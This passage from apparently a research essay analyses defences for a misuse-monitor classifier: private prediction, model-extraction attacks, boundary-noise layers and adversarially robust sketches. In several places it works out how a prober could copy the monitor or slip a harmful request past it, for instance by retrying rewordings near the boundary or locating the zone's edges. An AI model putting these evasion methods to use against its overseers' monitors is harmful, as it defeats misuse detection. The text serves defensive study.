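2. Train an ordinary classifier on each part.
3. When a query arrives, let all r classifiers vote, and let v be the number of votes to flag minus the number of votes to pass.
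4. Flag the input with probability 1/(1 + e^(−εv/2)), and otherwise let it through.

Each training example affects only one classifier, so changing it can change only one vote. This shifts v by at most 2 and changes the probability of either verdict by a factor of at most e^ε.

For an overall error rate of α, the theorem requires r = 6 ln(4/α)/ε classifiers, each with an error rate of at most α/4. With α = 5% and ε = 0.1, that is 263 classifiers. A third or more of them are wrong on at most 3.75% of inputs. On all other inputs, the random step gives the wrong verdict at most 1.25% of the time.

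The table shows four ways the 263 classifiers could vote. The third column gives the chance of a pass if one classifier switches its vote from flag to pass. The last column gives the average privacy loss, which Steinke's composition theorem adds up.

| Votes to flag and to pass | Chance of a pass | Chance after one switch | Average privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 and 0 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% | 0.00000001 |
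| 175 and 88 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.00007 |
| 140 and 123 | 29.9% | 32.1% | 0.00105 |
| 132 and 131 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 0.00125 |

A unanimous vote reveals almost nothing about any one example, because the verdict would almost certainly have been the same without it, but in a close vote one example can noticeably change the odds of the verdict. The average privacy loss is about 100,000 times larger when the vote is 140 to 123 than when it is 263 to 0.

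Simple accounting counts a privacy loss of ε = 0.1 for every answer, whether or not the classifiers agree. A more careful method counts less when they agree, so the privacy budget lasts longer on ordinary traffic. But the counted loss then depends on the training data, and *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) warns that reporting it can itself release private information. A company that uses this method should therefore keep its remaining budget secret. A prober who sends inputs close to the boundary will also use up the budget much faster than an ordinary user.

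### What private answers cost

Suppose the company wants a total ε of 1 over 10,000 answers, with a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. By the composition formula, each answer can then use an ε of only about 0.0019. With 263 classifiers, even a unanimous vote would produce the wrong verdict 44% of the time. To get the error back to 5%, the company would need about 14,000 classifiers. This number grows with the square root of the number of answers, so a million answers would require about 140,000 classifiers, or 280 million training examples at 2,000 per classifier.

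An error of 5% would also be far too high for a monitor when only 1% of traffic is misuse. For a single answer at ε = 0.1, reducing the error to 0.1% takes 498 classifiers instead of 263. Each must also have one-fiftieth of the error, which requires roughly 50 times as much data.

Some of the extra training data that private prediction needs is unavoidable. The amount depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. For flat boundaries in 1,000 dimensions, d is 1,001. Dwork and Feldman prove that any private prediction method needs on the order of d/(εα) examples to answer even one query, compared with about d/α for ordinary learning. At ε = 0.1, privacy therefore multiplies the data requirement by about ten.

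These figures apply when some rule in the class labels every example correctly. No rule does so when people disagree about what counts as misuse, and a majority vote can then reduce accuracy. Dwork and Feldman's general method for this case averages the votes and adds noise. Ignoring constant factors, it needs about 1/(εα) times as much data as ordinary learning, which is 200 times as much at ε = 0.1 and α = 5%.

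For a single threshold, they found an algorithm that needs far fewer examples. It sorts the examples by score and starts with even odds of a flag. It then raises the odds for each example labelled misuse that scores below the query, and lowers them for each one labelled harmless. A cap keeps the odds from becoming extreme. About 8,900 examples are enough for one answer at ε = 0.1, with an expected error at most about 1.1 times the sum of the best possible error and five percentage points.

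A company can avoid the limit on answers by making the training itself private. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can influence a training step and adds Gaussian noise. The finished model can then answer any number of queries with no further loss of privacy for its training examples, because nothing anyone computes from a private output can weaken the guarantee. Private prediction has to divide its privacy budget among the answers. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) includes a method that adds noise to the model's scores in proportion to the number of answers planned. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, cites experiments in which private training was often more accurate than private prediction for the same privacy when a service had to answer many queries, as a monitor that checks every request does, or had a lot of training data.

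### Answering without end

In *Private Everlasting Prediction*, Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) asked whether a private predictor could answer queries forever. They first proved that a predictor relying only on its original training set needs about as much data as private training does. This is because a user with unlimited computing power could query every possible input and record the answers, producing a complete classifier that still satisfied differential privacy. For a threshold on the real line, no amount of data is enough for private training.

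Their solution is to learn from the queries in rounds. At the start of a round, the predictor divides its labelled examples into parts and trains a classifier on each. It answers queries by a noisy vote among these classifiers, using the sparse vector technique so that votes with a clear majority use almost none of the privacy budget. At the end of the round, it relabels the queries to agree with a single rule and uses them as training data for the next round. The privacy guarantee covers the people who sent these queries as well as those in the original training set.

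A round can answer about (n/d)² queries, where n is the number of examples at its start. With d = 10 and 1,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the predictor trains 100 classifiers and answers 10,000 queries, which leaves it with ten times as much data. The number of examples grows only if n is larger than about d², so the initial sample has to be roughly the square of what ordinary learning needs.

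However, the constants are so large that the formula in the paper gives more than 10^24 initial examples for a single threshold, with an error limit of 30%, 80% confidence and ε just below 1. The general algorithm is also too slow to run for most classes of rules. The result therefore shows what is possible but does not yet provide a design for a monitor.

It also assumes that all queries come from the same distribution as the training data, and a few strange ones can spoil later answers. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024) requires only a share γ of the queries to be genuine, meaning that they come from that distribution. The general construction then needs about 1/(αγ) times as many initial examples, which is 40 times as many if half the queries are hostile and α is 5%. It needs more because most votes may no longer be clear and because only the genuine queries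 are useful as new training data.

Stemmer found a better method for box-shaped rules, which flag an input when each of its features lies within a certain range. The predictor keeps a set of examples near each side of the box. A query that reduces privacy usually falls among these examples, so it can replace one of them. The predictor therefore gains a new example for nearly every one it uses up, and the overhead grows only with the square of log(1/γ).

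Stemmer also addressed the small probability δ that the guarantee fails for a given query. If δ stays fixed, some query will eventually leak, so he made δ shrink over time fast enough that the total probability of failure remains small.

The robust version keeps the predictor accurate on genuine queries but guarantees nothing about its answers to hostile ones. This is a serious gap for a misuse monitor, whose main purpose is to judge hostile requests correctly. Naor and colleagues suggest that the predictor could learn from fresh unlabelled samples instead of queries. This would stop users from corrupting the predictor through their queries, but would not make its answers to hostile queries more accurate.

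### Why a private classifier can still be copied

Differential privacy limits how much the answers depend on any one training example, but the classifier's boundary depends on thousands of examples together. If k examples change, the bound on the ratio between an answer's probabilities before and after the change rises from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 1 and 10,000 training examples, the bound for replacing the whole training set is e^10,000, which is too large to limit the answers in practice.

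An accurate classifier must be free to change its answer if every example of one kind changes its label, and Dwork and Feldman's lower bound rests on this fact. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) distinguishes individual records, which differential privacy protects, from global information about the data, which it does not. The classifier's boundary is global information, so differential privacy does not protect it.

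Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, give a simple counterexample, a learning algorithm that always sets all the weights of a classifier to zero. The algorithm is perfectly private, with ε = 0, because its output never depends on the data. Yet anyone who can see the classifier's scores can recover all its weights.

The same calculation works on useful models. Logistic regression, a standard method, passes a weighted sum of the input's features through a fixed curve, so each score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 1,000 features has 1,001 unknowns, so 1,001 suitable queries are enough to copy it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries to copy a digit classifier they had trained on Amazon's service, and the copy agreed with it on every test input. When they could see only the labels, their adaptive method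 took 827 queries on average to copy simple two-class models with over 99% agreement.

Private prediction does not prevent this kind of copying. If the answers are accurate, a user can collect them as labelled examples and train a new classifier. Under standard learning theory, a user needs around 20,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, to learn a flat boundary in 1,000 dimensions with 5% error. Noise in the answers raises this number, but answers reliable enough for honest users can still be used to train a copy.

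Early experiments are consistent with the theory. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, copied handwritten-digit classifiers using only the labels they returned. Copies of classifiers trained with DP-SGD at ε between 0.2 and 1 were only 2.3 to 7.4% less accurate than a copy of a non-private model. Private training can also make the original less accurate, which may explain part of this loss. Adding noise to the answers had little effect on copying at ε = 2 or 8, but a large effect at ε = 0.25. This noise disrupts copying more directly than private training does, but honest users receive the same noisy answers.

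Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, studied extraction attacks on services that explain their predictions. Adding noise to the training data, at ε between 1 and 1.1, did not stop their attack or move the decision boundary much. Adding noise at ε = 1 to the boundaries shown in the explanations made the attack stronger, because the attacker tried a more varied set of inputs. Much more noise could stop the attack, but it harmed the explanations more than it harmed the copying.

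More recent work has not changed this conclusion. *SoK* (September 2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, finds that differentially private training is the strongest general protection for individual training records, but that users can still extract a model trained this way. It also cites tests in which practical DP-SGD settings reduced membership inference but could substantially lower the classifier's accuracy. Encryption does not solve the problem either. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) points out that even if a service encrypts its inputs and model throughout the calculation, a user who sees the prediction learns as much as from an unencrypted service.

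Tramèr and colleagues suggested changing what differential privacy protects. The definition would compare two models with slightly different parameters, instead of two training sets that differ in one example, and a user should not be able to tell the models apart from their answers. The researchers left open how to do this and how large a privacy budget it would need. One later approach adds the noise at the decision boundary.

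## Random answers near the boundary

Many extraction methods work by sending queries closer and closer to the decision boundary. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposes a defence that makes answers unreliable near the boundary and leaves them exact elsewhere. Its "boundary differentially private layer" sits between a finished classifier and its users, and handles each query as follows.

1. If the same query has already received a randomized answer, the layer returns that answer again.
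2. Otherwise, it runs the classifier and tests whether the query lies in the zone, meaning within a distance Δ of the boundary.
3. Outside the zone, it returns the classifier's verdict.
4. Inside the zone, it reverses the verdict with probability ρ, stores the result and returns it.

This is randomized response applied only to the zone, and the secret it protects is the boundary instead of a training example.

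### Testing the distance

The boundary of a neural network has no simple formula, so the layer cannot calculate a query's distance from it directly. Instead, it adds and subtracts Δ from each of the query's d features, one at a time, and runs the classifier on the resulting 2d "corner points". If the verdict at any corner differs from the query's, the boundary must cross the line between them, so the query is in the zone.

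The test finds every query in the zone only if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale and Δ is a Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes in all the features. The points within Δ of the query then form a diamond with the corner points as its tips, and a flat surface that cuts into the diamond must cut off at least one tip. With ordinary straight-line distance, the test can miss most of the zone. For example, if the boundary depends equally on 100 features, moving the query by Δ along one of them brings it only Δ/10 closer to the boundary, so the test detects only queries within a tenth of the intended distance.

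For data with 113 features, the test can take 226 extra runs of the classifier. The test stops at the first corner where the verdict changes, so queries in the zone often finish sooner than the rest. This saves computing time, but a user who measures response times could learn which queries are in the zone. To prevent this, a company would have to make all responses equally slow.

### What the guarantee covers

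The guarantee covers any two queries in the zone. Given the noisy verdicts that the user sees for them, the odds that their true verdicts are equal must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0.01, the probability that they are equal is therefore between 49.75% and 50.25%.

This condition determines the flip probability. Suppose the two noisy verdicts agree. If the true verdicts are equal, the layer flipped both or neither, which has probability (1 − ρ)² + ρ². If they differ, it flipped exactly one, which has probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). The ratio of these two probabilities has to be e^ε. Writing t for 1 − 2ρ, this becomes

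(1 + t²)/(1 − t²) = e^ε, so t² = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Solving for ρ gives the formula in the paper:

ρ = 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε).

At ε = 0.01, ρ is about 0.46. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) gives 0.48 for the same setting, which does not match the formula.

The derivation assumes that each verdict was equally likely to be a flag or a pass before the user saw any answers. A user who already knows one of the two true verdicts learns more, because the noisy answer to the other query shifts the odds by a factor of (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 1.15, whereas e^ε is 1.01. Under the usual definition of differential privacy, each answer in the zone therefore has an ε of about 0.14.

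The guarantee also doesn't cover what a user can learn by combining many answers. Zheng and colleagues' definition does not imply their claim that a user cannot find the boundary within the zone, no matter how many queries the user sends.

### A delay of 2/ε

The stored answers prevent a user from averaging out the noise by repeating one query. Without them, about 1,080 repeats would be enough for 99% confidence at ε = 0.01. But they do not stop a user from sending many slightly different queries from the same part of the zone, each of which gets its own random flip.

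To see what this costs the user, count a flag as +1 and a pass as −1. Among neighbouring points on one side of the boundary, the true verdicts average +1 or −1, while the noisy ones average +t or −t. The random error in an average of m answers is about 1/√m. Because the noise shrinks the signal by a factor of t, the user needs 1/t² times as many answers to see it equally clearly. This factor is 1/(1 − 2ρ)². From the formula for t² above, it equals (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 2/ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, the user needs about 200 times as many queries. (At ρ = 0.48 it would be 625.)

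The table gives the delay for three values of ε that Zheng and colleagues tested and one much smaller value. The last column assumes that 2% of traffic falls in the zone.

| ε | Flip probability | Extra queries needed | Share of all verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 22% | 3 times as many | 0.44% |
| 0.08 | 40% | 25 times | 0.80% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 200 times | 0.93% |
| 0.0001 | 49.6% | 20,000 times | 0.99% |

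The delay is only a constant factor, so a user with enough queries will still find the boundary. Suppose the zone covers 2% of the range in the search that otherwise finds a threshold in twenty answers. The user reaches the zone after about six exact answers. Inside it, each answer carries at most 0.0036 bits, so the remaining 14 halvings take roughly 4,000 answers.

The last row of the table suggests that a company could make the delay a hundred times longer while reversing hardly any more verdicts, since ρ cannot exceed one half. But the edges of the zone would still reveal the boundary. Nearly half the verdicts just inside an edge are reversed, compared with none just outside it. This contrast is much easier to detect than the slight imbalance in the middle of the zone, so an answer near an edge can carry up to 0.29 bits, about 80 times as much as one in the middle. The boundary lies midway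 between the edges, so finding them also locates the boundary. In the threshold example, this could take about 50 answers instead of 4,000.

A longer journal version of the paper, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2020), includes a variant in which the flip probability is close to one half at the boundary and falls gradually with distance. Its drawback is that it also reverses verdicts far from the boundary. At ε = 0.16, a setting from their experiments, the layer reverses 36% of verdicts at a distance of Δ and 12% at 8Δ.

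### Extraction as active learning

In active learning, a program chooses which examples a teacher should label, so that it can learn from as few labels as possible. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) points out that a user who copies a classifier is doing the same thing, with the classifier as the teacher. Any active learning algorithm that is allowed to make up its own examples can therefore be used to copy a classifier, with the same number of queries. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, a program that learns from random examples needs about d/α of them to reach an error of α, whereas active learning needs about d log(1/α). With 1,000 dimensions and an error of 0.1%, random examples would require about a million labels and active learning about 10,000, ignoring constants.

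The paper also covers classifiers that randomize their answers. If a classifier gives the wrong label with a fixed probability ρ below one half on every input, a user can repeat each query and take the majority answer. This multiplies the number of queries by 8/(1 − 2ρ)² and a logarithmic factor. Storing each answer and returning it whenever the query is repeated would block this method. However, the paper cites another algorithm that learns from a stream of fresh examples, and the number of queries it needs also grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

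In an experiment on a digit classifier with 64 features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a flat boundary almost exactly with 900 queries. When the classifier flipped 40% of its labels, they needed 36,546, about 40 times as many. At ρ = 0.4, 1/(1 − 2ρ)² is only 25, but the two tests used different algorithms. At Amazon's price at the time, the cost rose from $0.09 to $3.65. A 200-fold delay on all 900 queries would have raised the $0.09 to $18.

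They also tested an earlier defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which is closer to the boundary layer. It answers each query with a classifier drawn at random from a distribution of accurate ones. These classifiers agree on clear cases and disagree near the boundary, so most of the noise is there. The active learning algorithms failed because they chose queries so close to the boundary that the answers were wrong about half the time. A much simpler program succeeded by averaging the answers to random queries. It needed at most about 10,000 queries for a rough copy and about 10 million for one a hundred times more precise. Noise near the boundary can therefore remove the advantage of choosing queries well, but a user can still learn from ordinary examples.

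*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) disputes how well the comparison with active learning applies to complex models. Published attacks report copying a language classifier with about 2,000 queries, while active learning research reports weaker results in similar settings. The paper attributes most of the difference to data the attackers already had. If so, probing is less efficient than the attack papers suggest, but noisy answers also hinder it less, because a user with good data of their own relies less on the answers.

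### What the noise costs a monitor

If 2% of a monitor's traffic falls in the zone and ε is 0.01, the layer reverses 0.93% of all verdicts. Suppose a monitor handles a million requests and flags 10,000 of them, and that of the 20,000 requests in the zone, 4,000 are on the flagged side and 16,000 on the other. The layer then lets through about 1,860 requests that the monitor would have flagged, and flags about 7,430 that it would have let through. The total number of flags rises by more than half, but the monitor catches less misuse.

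The classifier is least reliable near the boundary, so some of the reversals correct its mistakes. If it is right 60% of the time in the zone, the reversals lower its accuracy there to about 51%, and the extra errors amount to only 0.19% of traffic. Even this small increase matters if a reversed verdict concerns a request for help with a weapon.

The layer protects the classifier from copying, but it helps a user who only wants to get one harmful request through, which is what the monitor is meant to prevent. A request in the zone that the monitor would have flagged now has a 46% chance of passing, and each rewording that stays in the zone gets a new random draw. After three attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 85%.

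### The Mushroom and Adult experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on two public datasets. Mushrooms has 8,124 records with 113 features, and the task is to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Adult has 48,842 census records with 109 features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network, then copied them with up to 20,000 queries that got closer and closer to the boundary. They measured how well the copying worked by the extraction rate, the share of inputs on which the copy agrees with the original.

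With Δ = 1/8 (on features scaled from −1 to 1) and ε = 0.01, the boundary layer lowered the extraction rate on queries in the zone by up to 12 percentage points, but it had little effect before about 5,000 queries. Another test, on the Mushroom data, compared the layer with a defence that flips verdicts at the same rate everywhere, adjusted so that both gave the same overall extraction rate. Inside the zone, the extraction rate was five to seven points lower with the boundary layer.

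The layer reversed many verdicts by a monitor's standards. In most tests, users received the true verdict more than 80% of the time, but the figure was lower for logistic regression on Adult. If the layer reverses 46% of the verdicts in the zone, then about 43% of queries were in the zone when users received the true verdict 80% of the time. At 90%, the share would still be 22%. An example with 2% of traffic in the zone is therefore far more favourable than these experiments. A narrower zone affects fewer honest users but also provides less protection. Reducing Δ from 1/8 to 1/64 lowered protection by as much as 12 points, while raising ε from 0.01 to 0.64 lowered it by at most four.

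In every test, the extraction rate levelled off by 20,000 queries. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as an upper limit for any number of queries. But with a 200-fold delay, 20,000 noisy answers give only about as much information as 100 exact ones, so the plateau is weak evidence of what a user could learn from several million. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that extraction in the original experiments "could be close to 90%" with a large number of queries.

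Xian and colleagues give a theoretical reason for a plateau. They consider a classifier that answers with a fair coin toss in some region. Suppose a second classifier of the same type disagrees with the original throughout that region and nowhere else. Both fit the answers equally well, so a user looking for the best fit cannot tell which is the original. On average, the user's copy then agrees with the original exactly as often as honest users get the true verdict. In the Mushroom and Adult results, both rates approach 80% as queries increase.

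This argument does not apply to every classifier. The zone covers both sides of the boundary, so the second classifier would have to flag a strip of inputs on the harmless side and pass a strip on the harmful side. A neural network could do this, but a classifier with a single flat boundary could not. In the flat-boundary case, the user can rule out the second classifier, and the original is the best fit that remains.

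The layer had less effect on image classifiers. In the journal version, an attack that searched for the boundary lost 4 points on handwritten digits and 2.7 on small colour photographs, while an attack that chose images at random lost 1.5 points on both.

### Noise that grows with leakage

The layer uses the same flip probability however much a user has already learned. Yan and colleagues consider this its main weakness and propose to increase the noise as information leaks out. A program they call Monitor (not a misuse monitor) estimates the leakage. It compares each query and its answer with the training data, and subtracts whatever overlaps with earlier queries. The ε for the next answer is

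√(p(L_t − L)),

where L is the leakage so far, L_t is the most the company will tolerate and p is a constant that depends on the total privacy budget. This curve falls slowly at first and steeply near the limit.

Yan and colleagues give an example with a limit of 10 and a total budget of 20/3, where ε starts at 1. In the boundary layer, these values give a flip probability of 16% at the start, 21% at half the permitted leakage, 30% at nine-tenths and 50% at the limit. Early users therefore get fairly accurate answers, even near the boundary. Like Thresholdout, the system stops answering when its budget runs out, which is impractical for a monitor.

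The noise can only be as good as the program's estimate of how much has leaked. In a test on a spam filter with 46 features, the attacker sent 47 different queries 17 times each and averaged the answers. The attacker's copy had then reached 69.9% on the measure of extraction, but the program estimated 60.7%. After 36 rounds, the copy had reached 89.9% and the estimate was 82.4%. An older warning system was much less accurate, estimating 29.5% and 60.0%. These estimates are based on correlations with the training data and do not prove a limit on what a user can learn.

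If each account has a separate total, users can get around it by opening several accounts, as with the Ladder. With a shared total, ordinary traffic gradually makes the answers worse for everyone.

### One stored choice for a whole region

*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, October 2026) presents a scheme for dealing with users who send many slightly different queries. It covers systems that use a user's data to predict scores and return the decision that scores best, for example which videos to recommend. Users see the decision but not the predicted scores. An attacker trying to recover the prediction model learns most from queries where two decisions are almost equally good.

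The defence returns the best decision unless the predicted costs are within a small angle, called the radius, of the point where a neighbouring decision would be best. In that case, it lists the best decision and all neighbours within the radius, then picks one at random. It stores this choice for the list, so every later query that produces the same list gets the same decision. Slightly different queries therefore no longer provide fresh noise to average out.

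Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the expected extra cost of the decisions is at most the product of the radius, the largest distance between two possible decisions, and the average size of the predicted costs. Halving the radius therefore halves this limit. They also prove a minimum error for attackers who treat every answer as the true best decision and fit a model to it. However, this minimum is at most the radius times the share of queries near a boundary, so it is small whenever the loss to honest users is small.

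In simulations with a radius of 0.0015, three versions of the attack kept improving up to 3,000 queries, the largest number tested. By then, their error was close to zero without the defence, but some error remained with it. Elmachtoub and colleagues did not simulate attackers who know how the defence works and account for it, and they leave this to future work.

They show that classification is a special case of their problem, in which the decision is a label. But a monitor has only two labels, so every query near the boundary produces the same list, "flag or pass". The company would pick one verdict at random and give it throughout the zone, which in effect moves the boundary slightly in one direction. A user could find the new boundary about as easily as the old one, and the new one determines which requests get through. The scheme hides more when there are many possible decisions, because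 the company then makes a separate random choice for each list.

### Why text has no obvious distance

All these boundary defences depend on measuring how close an input is to the boundary. In the Mushroom data, an input is a list of 113 numbers, and changing one of them by 1/8 is a well-defined step. Text has no such step. Adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, while rewriting every sentence may leave the meaning unchanged, so a count of changed words is a poor measure of how close a request is to misuse.

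A company could measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. With 4,096 numbers per text, the corner test would take up to 8,192 extra runs of the classifier for each request. If the company uses straight-line distance and the boundary depends equally on all the numbers, the test would detect only inputs within 1/64 of the intended distance. Most corner points would also not correspond to any actual text, so the classifier's outputs for them might mean little.

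In the journal version, Zheng and colleagues recognise similar problems with image networks, which have thousands of input features. They suggest testing distance at a middle layer of the network, which has fewer numbers, or using gradients, which show how quickly the output changes in each direction. Both methods require access to the classifier's internals, which a company has for its own monitor.

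Embeddings may not show which texts are hard to classify, either. Hughes and colleagues compared distances between embeddings and found nothing distinctive about such texts.

The simplest substitute for distance is the classifier's own score, with noise added to verdicts whose scores are close to the threshold. This takes no extra runs, but similar texts can have very different scores. If changing one word moves a request from well below the threshold to well above it, neither verdict gets noise, and the user learns which word made the difference.

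Stored answers have the same problem, because an extra comma turns a repeated query into a new one. To prevent this, the company would have to store one answer for each group of texts with the same meaning, and forming those groups would require a reliable measure of distance between texts.

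## Streaming algorithms that protect their secret seeds

A secret seed is easy to replace, but users can still learn it from an algorithm's answers. Researchers have worked out how to protect seeds in streaming algorithms, which process data too large to store. As each item arrives, the algorithm updates a small summary, called a sketch, and discards the item. Most sketches depend on hidden random choices, and the usual proofs of their accuracy assume that the data are independent of those choices.

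That assumption can fail when people see the results and react to them. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an internet provider that uses a sketch to detect suspicious traffic. When the provider reroutes or blocks some of the traffic, the attacker notices and spreads the rest more thinly. Later data then depend on the sketch's earlier answers, which depend on its seed.

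### A counter with random signs

One of the simplest sketches estimates the sum of the squares of the item counts, which is large when a few items make up most of the data. It gives every possible item a secret random sign, +1 or −1, and keeps a single counter. It adds an item's sign to the counter when the item arrives and subtracts the sign when the item leaves. The estimate is the square of the counter.

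Suppose three items occur 3, 1 and 2 times, so the true value is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Depending on the signs, the estimate is 36, 16, 4 or 0, with equal probability, and the average of these is 14. A single estimate is very rough, so practical sketches average the estimates from many counters, each with its own signs.

A user who can add and remove items and see the estimate can work out the signs of a one-counter sketch. When the only items present are one each of two kinds, the estimate is 4 if their signs agree and 0 if they differ. With 1,000 possible items, 999 such tests show which ones have the same sign as the first. If the user then adds one of each item with that sign, roughly 500 items, the true value is about 500 but the estimate is about 250,000.

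Adding counters to a sketch only delays the point at which a user can break it. Woodruff and Zhou show that a standard sketch with r counters can answer on the order of r adaptive queries, and that a user can break it with a number of the same order. If the user had to fix all the queries in advance, the sketch could answer a number that grows exponentially with r.

### Treating each seed as a private record

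The obvious remedy is to run a separate copy of the sketch for every answer, each with its own seed. No copy answers twice, so the user never learns anything about a seed still in use, but k answers require k copies.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) shows how to reuse the copies. They all process the same data, and the algorithm publishes a differentially private median of their answers. Differential privacy protects the list of seeds, which is treated as a dataset with one row per copy. Private prediction uses noisy votes to hide individual training examples in much the same way.

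This keeps the answers accurate for the same reason that private answers protect a holdout set. Suppose each copy is right with probability 9/10 on any data fixed in advance. If the whole transcript is private with ε = 1/100, the proof shows that, with high probability, at least 4/5 of the copies are still right on data that a user chooses after seeing the transcript. The private median has at least 2/5 of the answers on each side, and at most 1/5 of all the answers are wrong, so each side includes a correct answer and the median lies within the range of the correct ones.

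The number of copies follows from the composition theorem. A private median can miss the true middle of the list by roughly 1/ε₀ places, where ε₀ is the privacy loss of one answer. With c copies, this error must be a small fraction of c, so ε₀ must be at least some multiple of 1/c. The total loss over k answers grows like ε₀√k, which is proportional to √k/c at the smallest allowed ε₀. To keep the total loss below a fixed limit, c must therefore grow in proportion to √k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million answers need on the order of a thousand copies.

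The constants are large, however. *Dynamic Algorithms Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Beimel, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) states most of them for a closely related method. For a million answers and a 1% chance of any failure, its formula gives more than 400 million copies, so using a fresh copy for every answer would take far fewer. The constants were chosen to make the proof work and are probably much larger than necessary.

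### Paying only when the answer changes

Many statistics change slowly, and Hassidim and colleagues use this to save privacy budget. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. It feeds each new item to all the copies.
2. It counts how many copies disagree with the last published estimate, and compares this number, with noise added, to a noisy threshold of about half the copies.
3. If the number is below the threshold, it publishes the old estimate again.
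4. Otherwise, it publishes a new private median and uses up one unit of its budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops.

Steps 2 to 4 use the sparse vector technique, as Thresholdout does, so repeating an old estimate adds no privacy loss. The number of copies needed therefore depends on how often the true value can change by more than the tolerance, not on the number of answers. For example, a count of distinct items that grows from one to a million without ever falling can rise by 10% at most about 145 times. An earlier method by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues uses a new copy for each change, so it needs about 145 copies. The private median needs on the order of √145, or about 12, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

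If users can also remove items, the saving may disappear, because a user who repeatedly adds and removes the same item can force a large change with every update.

### Upper and lower bounds in 2026

For data that only grow, later methods have made the private median unnecessary in many cases. Woodruff and Zhou compare the memory needed to count distinct items within a relative error α. Ignoring logarithmic factors, memory grows like 1/α³ for Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' method, 1/α^2.5 for the private median and 1/α² for a newer method that estimates changes separately. At an error of 1%, these factors are 1,000,000, 100,000 and 10,000. The newer method needs close to the memory an ordinary sketch needs when nobody reacts to its answers.

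Deletions make the problem much harder. Nearly all algorithms for streams with deletions use linear sketches, whose counters are weighted sums of the item counts, like the counter with random signs. According to *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (2026), a linear sketch that must withstand adaptive updates needs almost as much memory as a full list of the counts. Many researchers suspected that every algorithm needed this much memory.

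Gribelyuk and colleagues proved them wrong for the sum of squares. A linear sketch makes all its random choices at the start, so a patient user can gradually work them out. Gribelyuk and colleagues' algorithm starts new sketches with fresh randomness partway through the stream. The data then consist of an old part, which only the old sketch has processed, and a new part. If the two parts are unrelated, the algorithm can estimate each part's sum of squares from that part's sketch and add the estimates. If they are related, this total is wrong, but the new part then contains information about the old one. The algorithm uses the old sketch to detect such errors and learns from each, so it needs to reveal little about that sketch's seed. Its memory grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of possible items.

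Woodruff and Zhou report that newer work covers a family of similar statistics. For sums of higher powers, such as cubes, the best known robust algorithms still need memory that grows with a power of the stream's length. It is still unknown whether this is unavoidable.

A company that cannot renew its random choices faces a stricter limit. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) studies a common sketch for finding frequent items. The standard version fails after about as many queries as its size, while the paper's improved version can answer about the square of that number. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) shows that no other way of calculating answers from the sketch could do much better. The paper's attack works even if the user does not know how the sketch calculates its answers, so keeping the formula secret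 does not help. Only the last input in the attack depends on earlier answers.

*One Attack to Rule Them All* (2024) proves a similar limit for sketches that count distinct items. The limit holds even if each answer is a single bit indicating whether a set is clearly small or clearly large, with either answer acceptable in between. Of all these problems, this one is the most like a monitor's verdict. In October, *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) extended the limit to all linear sketches that estimate the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

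These results imply that the √k growth in copies cannot be improved in general if the random choices stay fixed. The guarantees are also weaker than "the square of the size" suggests. According to the October paper, the number of queries that methods using several copies can answer is about α⁴ times the square of the total size, where α is the tolerance. For a sketch with 1,000 counters and a tolerance of 10%, that is only 100 queries, ignoring constant factors.

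Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer (2025), in *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier*, avoided the limit for queries that overlap little. Their counting sketch can answer exponentially many adaptive queries if the number of queries containing any one item is at most about the square of the sketch's size. This would not help against a prober who keeps returning to one topic.

### Bloom filters and a secret key

A Bloom filter is a compact list used to test whether an item belongs to a set. It starts as a row of zeros. For each item in the set, random functions pick several positions, which the filter changes to ones. To test an item, the filter checks that item's positions and returns "yes" if they all contain ones. It never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes returns "yes" for one outside it. For a million items and a 1% error rate, such a list needs at least 6.64 million bits, or about 830 kilobytes.

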